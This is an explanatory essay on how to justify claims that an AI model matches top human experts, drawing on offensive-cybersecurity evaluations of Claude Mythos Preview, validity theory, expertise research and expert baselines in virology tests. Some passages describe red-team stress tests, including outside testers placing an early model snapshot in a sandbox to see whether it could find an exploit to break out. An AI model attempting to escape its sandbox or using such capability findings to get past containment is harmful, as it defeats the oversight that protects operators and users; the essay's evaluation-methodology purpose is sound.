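# How to justify claims that an AI model matches top human experts

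## What does it mean to say that a model matches top human experts?

Expert parity is the claim that an AI model performs at least as well as a stated group of human experts on stated tasks under stated conditions. AI developers, independent evaluators and governments make such claims in fields such as computer security and biology, and some decisions about releasing models depend on them. The most direct evidence is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks as the model. Good baselines are scarce. *HumanVQA* (2026), a paper on tests of image understanding, audited 101 reports on such tests and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

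Offensive cybersecurity, the craft of breaking into computer systems, offers a recent example. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners, who would use it to secure important software. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models now code well enough to "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using one, for example to take control of the machine that runs the software. Lower on the page, Anthropic put it differently, saying that the leading models were becoming "competitive with the best humans" at this work.

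These are different claims. If a model outperformed 95% of the world's security researchers but lost badly to the other 5%, "all but the most skilled" would be true and "competitive with the best" would be false. The comparison group also changed as the news spread. Quartz (2026) reported that the model surpassed all but the most skilled "human security researchers", who are much harder to beat than "humans". Anthropic has since released models with stronger cyber abilities, so the April wording no longer describes the state of the art, but it is still a good example of how people phrase such claims.

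### The six parts of a parity claim

Anthropic's sentence does not specify the system, the people it is compared with, the level among those people, the tasks, the conditions, or the measure of success. Anyone who wanted to check the claim would have to settle all six.

A hacking test measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal and using tools such as a command line. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold that Anthropic used. A container with no internet access holds the target program and its source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs the model inside the container with a short prompt to find a security vulnerability, and each copy of the model focuses on a different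 file. A final copy reviews the bug reports and filters out the trivial ones.

The system also has a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may read and write during one attempt, and is roughly comparable to a person's working time. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks and found that the model was still improving at that limit. Scaffold, prompt and budget are all part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the best performance of a model or a person, and weak elicitation of either one biases the comparison.

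A model's name can also mislead, because it may refer to more than one version. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces part of the public argument over Mythos Preview to the use of that name for both an early checkpoint and the stronger version that partners received in April. The AI Security Institute at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Epoch AI notes that, by the institute's own account, the April version completed it in three of ten attempts.

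The claim that a model matches "humans" is almost meaningless. Suppose that one person in a thousand can find and exploit a software vulnerability at all. Someone of median skill in that group surpasses 99.95% of humanity, but may be unremarkable among penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Even within a chosen group, the average member, the member at the 80th percentile and the best member are very different standards of comparison. A top expert is someone in the upper tail of measured performance among practitioners of a field, but the term means little unless the speaker specifies which part of the tail, such as the top fifth or the top ten people alive.

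The phrase "finding and exploiting" covers two skills, which Epoch AI assesses separately. It compiled the public evidence and judged Mythos Preview a major advance at developing exploits, but could not tell how large an advance it was at discovering vulnerabilities. The types of test also differ. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking puzzle whose solver must recover a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely attempt a full attack. Outside the laboratory, researchers may look for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the AI Security Institute's expert-level CTFs, but that result is weak evidence of how likely it is to find a zero-day in a web browser.

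Conditions include the time, tools, and source code available to the people and the model, whether they can look things up, and whether anybody is defending the target. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers should state how many people took part in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

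The same results can produce different headline figures, depending on how success is measured. The Last Ones, another of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, which gives a success rate of 30% or an average completion rate of 69%. The reported cost also depends on which runs are counted. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $50. It was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

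With all six parts filled in, the claim might read:

> The April 2026 version of Claude Mythos Preview, running in Claude Code for a thousand attempts at a total cost of $20,000, finds at least as many memory-safety vulnerabilities in OpenBSD as a researcher at the 90th percentile of those who look for such flaws full-time. The researcher has the same source code and debugging tools, and four weeks of paid work. Only flaws that OpenBSD's maintainers confirm as serious are counted.

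The details about the machine follow Anthropic's account. The percentile, the four weeks and the counting rule are illustrations, because the announcement gives other kinds of evidence and has no human baseline to take them from. The long version is clumsy, but someone could test it and find it false.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Matches top experts" may mean any of four things. It may mean that the model's average score on a test equals the experts' average. It may mean that the model does as well on every task as the best person at that task. It may mean that an employer could put the model in an expert's job. Or it may mean that the model's work has as much effect in the world as the experts' work.

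A model can easily match experts on average without matching them on every task. For example, if five specialists each solve six of ten tasks, they may together solve all ten. A model that solves seven outscores each of them but still fails three tasks, each of which at least one specialist can solve. This matters in security because a serious attacker or defender can assemble a team and assign browser work to a browser specialist.

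A model can likewise get full marks on a test and still fail against a realistic target. Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from four competitions. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that describes the model's testing, Anthropic reported that the model attempted 35 of these challenges and solved each one in all ten trials. No person can score higher, so the model matches or beats any expert's score on those tasks. Anthropic also described a harder exercise, in which outside testers put an early snapshot of the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with correct settings and up-to-date patches. The model found no new exploit. It therefore did not match the real-world effect of an expert who can break such a sandbox, but the system card gives no human result for the exercise, so we don't know from it how many experts can.

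Replacing experts is an even stricter standard, because a job includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. The clearest evidence comes from AI research, where Anthropic judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview "does not seem close" to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, although the model did very well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as formal tests. Anthropic relied mainly on its own daily use of the model and conceded that outsiders would find this basis hard to inspect. That weakens the evidence, but the judgement still deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest.

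Effect in the world need not be the hardest of the four to reach. A model that is worse than an expert on any single attempt can still do more in total, because its owner can run thousands of copies. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview reached its first users. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of usage credits into the project, and older models with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. The rise therefore reflects both skill and spending, and a claim about skill needs evidence that separates them.

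### From a test score to an effect in the world

Specialists in educational testing have long dealt with the same problem in examinations for people. A mark records how a student performed on one occasion, but the school wants to know what the student can do. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that validity belongs to the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. He later developed this approach in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) explains that the tester first states every inference and assumption between the observed performance and the conclusion, then gathers evidence on whether each is plausible. Kane warned that skipping the first step creates "potential for mischief", because testers can accumulate evidence that was easy to collect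 without anyone knowing what it supports.

Kane usually illustrated the method with four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. He meant them as examples, not a checklist. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt the approach to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They write the general form as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. The scores alone never imply the inference, and the further it goes beyond them, the more assumptions it needs. An argument for a claim about hacking goes from the score to performance on similar tasks, then to ability in the whole domain, and then to the effect of that ability.

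The model's score has to be correct before it can be compared with experts' scores. Anthropic found that its Cybench grading had marked some successful answers as failures, and had to correct earlier models' results.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score supports conclusions about similar tasks if the test data are independent of the model, randomly sampled from that kind of task, and numerous enough. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, breaks independence. Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days partly for this reason, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Problems with sampling can be harder to notice. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, starting from 50 categories of crash, and nearly every success used the same two bugs.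 These attempts are therefore much weaker evidence about flaws the model has not yet seen than results on 250 separate problems would be.

We can infer ability in a domain from performance on similar tasks only if the tasks cover the domain. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs, which are errors in how a program handles computer memory, partly because automatic tools can confirm them almost perfectly and partly because the team knew them well. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the best-checked evidence comes from one family of flaws. "Software vulnerabilities" also includes logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, and no comparable automatic check exists for these.

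The effect a model can have depends on the defenders it faces as well as on its ability. The AI Security Institute notes that its cyber ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A bank's defenders might catch a human intruder within an hour if the intruder set off as many alarms as the ranges allow.

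Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even if two inferences are each warranted, an inference that combines them may not be. This usually happens because the same term refers to different things. Two studies may both test "the model" even though the scaffold, the users or the version changed between them, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview. Reynolds also cites sellers of legal-research software who advertised it as free of invented answers because of how it was designed. An evaluation later found invented answers in more than 17% of queries.

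A claim of parity requires all this reasoning for both the model and the people, and a link may hold for only one of them. When Freiesleben and Zezulka reviewed ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, they noted that models scored 11% to 14% worse on a fresh set of images collected in the same way, while the ranking of the models stayed intact. The stable ranking is reassuring to somebody choosing between models, but it doesn't show that a person who tied with a model on the old images would tie with it on the new ones. The same doubt applies to hacking puzzles. An employer who hears that an applicant has won CTF competitions can reasonably guess that the applicant also knows when to stop before a fragile system crashes, because such abilities tend to go together in people. The same score from a model does not support that guess without separate evidence.

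## Who counts as a top expert, and how can one tell?

To compare a model with a security researcher at the 90th percentile, we first have to identify who is at that level. Psychologists who study expertise face the same problem, since they must decide which people are experts before they can investigate what makes them good. Many decide by measuring performance. In the expert-performance approach, which Anders Ericsson and Jacqui Smith set out in 1991, researchers look for people who are reliably superior at tasks that represent the work of a field, then study them under controlled conditions. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) explain that researchers using this approach prefer these measurements to indirect signs such as credentials, education or other people's estimates.

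Chess is the classic case. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), recount how the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. Choosing moves is what chess players do, and an experimenter can give everyone the same position. An equivalent test for vulnerability research would give every participant the same program, containing a serious flaw known only to the testers.

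An expert's superiority also has to be repeatable. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn against judging experts by how well they reason, because an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the planets without predicting anything.

### Experience, credentials and reputation

Measuring performance is expensive, so most people who need experts use a cheaper proxy, usually years of experience. Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, traces the popular ten-year rule to research on famous composers and chess masters. Ten years was an average, and people differ widely in how much practice they need. Some become competent journeymen, able to work without supervision, and stay at that level for the rest of their careers. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, likewise held that long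 experience is necessary for very high performance but doesn't guarantee it.

In some fields, experience seems to add almost nothing after the initial training. Ericsson describes a study in which patients were randomly assigned to psychotherapists, and those with advanced degrees and decades of practice were not reliably more successful than novices with three months of training. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 novice forecasts of what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts did little better than the novices, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

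Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed many such results in 1991 and asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they found that simple statistical formulas often predict better than experts. Part of their explanation is that experts like rules in which one fact changes the meaning of another, such as "accept the applicant if the grades and the test scores are both good". Such rules are easy to apply and make a good story, but their cut-offs are crude and people apply them beyond the cases they were drawn from. An expert may therefore explain a case in detail and still predict its outcome wrongly.

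The same review found that full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Yet *An introduction to the second edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* gives medical specialists as a standard example of real expertise, because they are far more likely than advanced students to diagnose a disease correctly. Both findings can be true because detecting a lesion and diagnosing a disease are different tasks, even though a medical credential covers both.

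Experts' status among their colleagues was a poor guide to their accuracy in a study of 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011, *Expert Status and Performance*). At each of six workshops, the participants introduced themselves briefly and rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.68 to 0.94), and the ratings also tended to rise with years of experience. But none of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant.

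Reputation may still be of some use. The workshops had between 13 and 25 people each, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to count as significant, and after discussion the better-regarded people were somewhat more accurate in five of the six workshops. The questions also asked for numerical estimates, which may not be what those people were admired for. Still, anyone who picks "top experts" by asking around will probably get experienced, well-known people, who may or may not be the best.

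### When does experience produce skill?

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuitive skill, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters and nurses whose judgement was excellent. But they agreed that people develop this skill if their environment contains reliable cues and they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander, for example, can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, but nobody can learn to make accurate long-term political forecasts, even with years of practice, because there are no reliable cues to learn.

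Shanteau had already argued in *Competence in experts* (1992) that expert competence depends partly on the task. As Kahneman and Klein report, he found good evidence of expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were expert at some parts of their work but not at others.

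On this account, experience should be a better guide to skill in some parts of security than in others. Someone who writes exploits finds out within minutes whether an attempt works and can try again, while someone who reviews a program and declares it safe may not learn of a missed flaw for years, if ever. So twenty years of writing exploits is probably better evidence of skill than twenty years of reviewing programs. This is an inference from other professions and from research on quick intuitive judgements, whereas much hacking is slow and deliberate. It still suggests that reviewers most need a performance test before anyone compares a model with them.

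### Measuring judgement without an answer key

A test of exploit writing has an obvious standard, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Other security work lacks such a standard. For example, if two analysts disagree about how serious a bug is, there may be no correct rating to check them against. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues, 2002) addresses this problem and explores an index called CWS, after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau.

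The idea is to treat a judge as a measuring instrument. A good thermometer gives different readings in hot and cold water, and the same reading each time in the same water. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define the index as

> CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

With numerical ratings, discrimination is the variance between cases, and inconsistency is the variance within repeated ratings of the same case. Strictly, both are "mean squares" from an analysis of variance. Suppose two analysts each rate the severity of five bugs from 0 to 10, then rate them all again a month later without seeing their earlier answers.

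| Bug | First analyst's two ratings | Second analyst's two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 1, 5 |
| B | 4, 2 | 5, 1 |
| C | 4, 6 | 3, 7 |
| D | 6, 8 | 5, 9 |
| E | 8, 6 | 9, 5 |

Both analysts have the same average rating for each bug: 3, 3, 5, 7 and 7. The variance of those averages is 4, which is doubled to give 8 for discrimination because each average comes from two ratings. The first analyst's two ratings of each bug are two points apart, which gives a variance within cases of 2. The second analyst's are four points apart, which gives 8. The first analyst's index is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and the second's is 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Random ratings would produce an index of roughly 1, so there is no evidence from these ratings that the second analyst can tell the bugs apart. Five bugs are too few for a real test, since random ratings would reach an index of 4 about 8% of the time.

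The index has detected real differences in skill. When Shanteau and colleagues reanalysed data on auditors, the index correctly separated groups with different levels of expertise. Weiss and colleagues tested it on two tasks where they could also measure accuracy exactly. The correlation between rankings by CWS and by accuracy was 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. However, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no significant difference in CWS between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. Either the pilots had no special skill at this task or the index missed it, and without correct answers it is hard to say which.

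A more basic objection is that a consistently wrong judge scores well. If the first analyst reversed the scale, calling the most dangerous bugs trivial and the trivial ones dangerous, the index would still be 4. A program that rated each bug by the length of its name would give that bug the same rating every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite. Weiss and colleagues accept this point and call the index "necessary but not sufficient". It can help disqualify someone whose ratings are erratic, but it can't establish that anyone is an expert, and it would be especially misleading for software that gives the same answer every time.

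### How far above the average are the best?

Even when testers have measured competent professionals properly, what they can infer about the best people in the field depends on how performance is distributed. On a bell curve, most people are near the average and even the best are not very far from it. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued in *The Best and the Rest* that individual performance usually follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution instead, in which a few people produce far more than everyone else.

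They gathered 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and counted things such as published articles, award nominations, votes and home runs. They left out people measured only by supervisors' ratings, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. For each sample, they calculated how badly a bell curve and a Pareto curve fitted the data. In the largest study, of authors in leading academic journals, the Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 fields.

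The table below shows why the shape matters, using invented numbers for security researchers who find an average of ten serious flaws a year. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 3. On the Pareto curve, the share of researchers who find more than *x* flaws is (5/*x*)², for any *x* above 5.

| Position among researchers | Flaws a year, bell curve | Flaws a year, Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 7 |
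| Top 10% starts at | 14 | 16 |
| Top 1% starts at | 17 | 50 |
| Top 0.01% starts at | 21 | 500 |

If a model finds 20 flaws a year, twice the human average, then only about one researcher in 2,300 does better on the bell curve, but one in 16 does on the Pareto curve. Both curves have the same average, so knowing that a model doubled the average professional's result isn't enough to determine whether it is close to the best. Even "top 1%" is vague if the tail is heavy, because it includes researchers who find 50 flaws a year and others who find 500 or more.

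O'Boyle and Aguinis provide strong evidence that the kinds of output they counted don't follow a bell curve. Their evidence that output follows a Pareto curve instead is weaker, because they compared only those two curves and another lopsided curve might fit better. Their study of researchers also included only people with at least one article in a leading journal, so it leaves out everyone who tried and failed to publish in one, and with them the lower part of the distribution.

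In another reply, Beatty, a researcher in personnel psychology, points out that the shape of the curve depends heavily on how an organisation defines performance. Recording only rare and brilliant events is bound to make some people look like stars, whereas recording every contribution may reveal many highly competent people with different strengths. Beatty also advises comparing only people who do comparable jobs. Both points matter in security, where rare events are the easiest things to count, and where a researcher who spends all year looking for flaws will naturally report more of them than a colleague who spends most of the year fixing them.

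The best experts can also be further above average in output than in skill. Someone who finds ten times as many flaws as a colleague may have better tools, more free time or an easier target. If both spent a week on the same program, the gap could shrink considerably, or only one of them might be able to find a flaw at all. It is safest to assume that the best may be very far above average until a test on common tasks shows otherwise.

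### Finding the elite in security

The best chess players are easy to identify. A player's rating is based on results against other rated players, so it accounts for their strength. Under the usual formula, a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91% of the available points. Everyone plays the same game, nearly all the strong players take part, and anyone can look up the world's top ten. Kahneman and Klein describe standardised measures like this as rare. Security has no comparable measure, so people who want to identify its top experts have to rely on several partial records.

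Rankings from capture-the-flag competitions are in some ways the closest thing to a chess rating, because the contestants face the same puzzles in the same period and the scoring is objective. But the best-known ranking, on the website CTFtime, is of teams, and a high place may reflect a large team or one brilliant member. The puzzles are also made to be solved, usually within a weekend, whereas a researcher who examines a real program doesn't know whether it contains a usable flaw. A high ranking is good evidence that a team is skilled at such puzzles. Many excellent professionals don't compete, so the absence of a ranking is almost no evidence that someone lacks skill.

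Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products, and the platforms that run them publish leaderboards. The targets are real, and the company has a financial reason to reject worthless reports, but participants choose their own targets and hours. Someone who automates the search for a common mistake and runs it against thousands of websites can collect more points than someone who spends six months on one very difficult flaw. A leaderboard position therefore reflects persistence and business sense as well as technical skill, and testers should look at the individual reports before they treat the highest-ranked participants as the top hackers.

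Records of published vulnerabilities have a similar weakness. The public CVE catalogue gives each listed flaw an identifier, and security advisories often credit the finder. But people can build up a high count by examining neglected software, where flaws are plentiful. A few working exploits against a fully updated browser or phone are far stronger evidence of skill than a hundred minor entries. The record also misses some of the top experts, because people who find flaws for intelligence agencies or sell them privately have strong reasons not to publish. Outsiders don't know how good those people are, which seriously weakens any claim about "the best humans".

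Certificates are the least useful of these signs for identifying top experts, though some involve a real test. The OSCP examination, for example, gives candidates about a day to break into a set of computers. Passing shows a certain level of practical skill, but everyone who passes gets the same certificate, so it can't be used to tell a competent tester from an outstanding one.

The contest Pwn2Own comes closer to what Ericsson and Smith had in mind. Researchers have a limited number of attempts to demonstrate previously unknown exploits against up-to-date commercial products in front of judges, so success is hard to fake. But contestants choose their targets and do most of the work beforehand, sometimes over months and sometimes in teams. The results therefore show that they can exploit these products, but not how long it took or how often they failed.

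Each record has its own faults, so it makes sense to combine them. Hoffman recommends using at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: detailed career interviews, professional achievements or licences, measured performance on familiar tasks, whom colleagues consult, and close study of how a person thinks and what they know. In a project on weather forecasters, these kinds of evidence agreed well. The people whom colleagues consulted about particular problems had also spent more time forecasting, and the experts reached 85% accuracy on summer thunderstorms, which are especially hard to forecast. Hoffman concedes that nobody has yet gathered cases in which the method failed, so its reliability is still uncertain.

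A comparison with an AI model should include measured performance as evidence of who is a top expert. Testers could first list people with confirmed exploits against difficult targets, then ask practitioners whom they would call about a specific problem, which is a better question than who is famous. These steps would produce candidates, but only the candidates' results on the same tasks could show which of them are in the upper tail of performance and how far ahead they are.

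### There may be no single top expert

Kahneman and Klein call the unevenness that Shanteau found among nurses and auditors "fractionated expertise", and they think it is the rule in professional work. Security is an extreme case, because the people who attack browsers, websites, encryption, industrial controllers and corporate networks use different tools and learn from different mistakes. A researcher who is among the best in the world at escaping a browser's sandbox may be ordinary at moving through a company's network unnoticed.

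An overall ranking would hide who is best in each area. If three specialists each score 9 out of 10 in a different area and 3 in the other two, a generalist who scores 6 in all three would rank first on average without being the best in any of them. If one area counted for most of the total, that area's specialist would rank first instead. No weighting is neutral, because a bank, a browser maker and an intelligence agency need different skills.

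"Top expert in security" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody names the kind of work, and the percentile has to refer to people who do that work. Percentiles stop being useful in the narrowest specialities. If only forty people in the world can reliably carry out a certain kind of attack, the top 1% of them is less than one person. A developer who says a model matches the best at that attack is comparing it with a few people, and should be able to say who they are or at least what they have done.

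## Which experts should be tested, and how many?

Testers who want to compare a model with an exploit writer at the 90th percentile need scores from enough exploit writers to know where that percentile lies. Few published baselines include nearly enough experts. The most instructive baselines are in biology, where developers have compared one model after another with the same small groups of virologists and laboratory scientists.

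### Building a human baseline

Testers start by deciding which population the sample should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, proposes comparing AI systems with people in general by testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. The same calculation works for experts, but it is harder to say who belongs in the group. If testers count every penetration tester with a year's experience, the 80th percentile will be much lower than if they count only people who have broken into an up-to-date browser.

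Testers then recruit experts, usually whichever ones they can reach. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which about forty people attempted problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics questions. The contestants were specialists and exceptional undergraduates, mostly from the Boston area, which has few experts in analysis, a branch of mathematics. The contest is therefore weak evidence of how well the best experts in analysis would do.

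Screening removes people who are unqualified, aren't trying or have an unfair advantage. *HumanVQA* included eight attention checks and excluded participants who failed more than two. Epoch AI dropped a problem because one of the contestants had written it. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited its baseline experts separately from the experts who built the test. Testers should set the screening rules before they see the scores, because excluding people for doing badly would raise the baseline.

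Specialists should answer questions from their own field, but the testers should choose the questions, because experts might pick the easiest ones while the model has to answer them all. *SciPredict* matched each person's expertise to the subject of the task. If experts answer different questions, the fairest comparison is between each expert and the model on the questions that expert answered.

Some participants will give up, and those who are doing badly have the most reason to. Suppose twenty experts start a two-day hacking test on which they would average 40% if they all finished, but five who would have scored 20% each quit. The other fifteen average about 47%, so the dropouts have raised the baseline by about seven points. Dropouts can also lower a baseline, for instance if the best people leave for paid work. Testers should report how many people started and how many finished, and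 decide in advance how to count those who quit.

### What published baselines leave out

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for AI tests and concluded that existing methods are "neither sufficiently rigorous nor sufficiently well-documented" to reliably measure differences between people and models. Their checklist covers how to design, carry out and report a baseline.

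*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws several warnings from this review. Many baselines have too few people, which makes the estimates noisy. Recruitment can introduce selection bias. Testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the scores less comparable with the model's. Some reports describe a model as "above human average" without stating how expert the humans were.

Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The calculation is simpler if testers only want to estimate experts' average score. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, testers need about 35 randomly chosen experts to estimate the average to within 5 points with 95% confidence, and about 140 to estimate it to within 2.5.

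In the *HumanVQA* audit, 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline didn't say how many people produced the baseline score. Readers therefore can't check whether those studies were careful.

The STREAM standard separates the minimum that a developer should report from what earns full credit:

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications; for experts, their specific field and their education or experience | How the testers recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
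| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems |

The developer should include these details in its own report even if another organisation collected the baseline. But STREAM only sets standards for reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with three badly chosen experts if it described them fully.

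Even a well-documented human baseline can mislead if it is compared with the wrong model score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its biology and chemistry tests, so *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added some from other publications. It warned that on one virology test the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. On an early version of that test, OpenAI's o3 scored 59% in the easier format and 44% in the harder one.

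### Three groups of biologists

In 2026, OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra against three expert baselines, including one from that virology test. For each baseline, OpenAI used the experts' 80th-percentile score as an indicative threshold. Reaching it is a sign that the model may need stronger safeguards.

| Test | Experts | Experts' 80th percentile | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% |
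| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts | 36.4% | 48.4% |

OpenAI also calculated higher scores for the model by counting its refusals as successes. In each of the three tests, the model stays on the same side of the experts' 80th percentile as it did before this change.

The Virology Capabilities Test has the best-documented baseline. It comes from the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the test. SecureBio says in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it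 recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research.

The 36 experts in the baseline averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they answered questions in their own sub-areas and had internet access. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, add that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

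The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile. The rounding is harmless, but luck may have affected the figure much more. Suppose that all the virologists were equally skilled, with a 22% chance of answering any question correctly, and that each answered ten questions. About one in six would get at least four right, and the 80th-percentile score would be three out of ten, or 30%. Luck alone could therefore produce almost the same figure. Real virologists surely differ in skill, but the fewer questions each one answers, the more the highest scores reflect luck.

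When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored all but one of the experts on World Class Biology, a test of very rare knowledge. The remaining expert had answered only two questions.

The other two baselines in the table come with fewer details. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about errors that its creators inserted into published laboratory protocols. The 19 scientists in its baseline group each had a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 protocols that aren't available online, and OpenAI describes its baseline group only as 12 independent PhD experts. In its account of these two tests, OpenAI doesn't say how much time the experts had or what they could look up, so the account falls short of STREAM's minimum.

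The experts' qualifications also limit what these baselines can show. A scientist with a PhD and just over a year in the laboratory may be very capable, but has far less experience than someone who has run a virology laboratory for twenty years. The 80th percentile of a group that includes many less experienced scientists could be near the middle of a group of senior specialists. OpenAI's comparison can support the claim that GPT-6 Astra outscores most virologists of the kind SecureBio tested, but not that it matches the best virologists in the world.

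### What small samples reveal about the upper tail

Suppose, generously, that testers draw their experts at random from the right population. If *q* is the share of the population that counts as top experts, the chance that a sample of *n* people includes at least one of them is

> 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 12 people, the chance that all of them fall below the true 80th percentile is 0.8¹², or about 7%. In that case, a model could beat all 12 and still be below the 80th percentile of the population. The chance that the 12 include anyone from the top 1% is about 11%. It rises to 30% with 36 people and reaches 95% with 299.

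The table below shows how uncertain an estimate of the 80th percentile is with groups the size of OpenAI's. In a group of 36, for example, the eighth-best person is closest to the 80th percentile. The last column gives the range that would contain that person's true percentile in the population 95% of the time.

| Group size | Person closest to the 80th percentile | True percentile of that person |
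|---|---|---|
| 36 | Eighth best | 64th to 90th |
| 19 | Fourth best | 60th to 94th |
| 12 | Third best | 52nd to 95th |

With 12 experts, a score that appears to be at the 80th percentile may actually be barely above the median or in the top 5%. Tripling the group to 36 narrows this range, but it is still wide.

Claims about a model's percentile have the same problem. In the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists when compared with each on questions in that expert's specialty. If all 36 experts took part in the comparison, o3 beat 34 of them. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for its true position runs from about the 81st percentile to the 99th.

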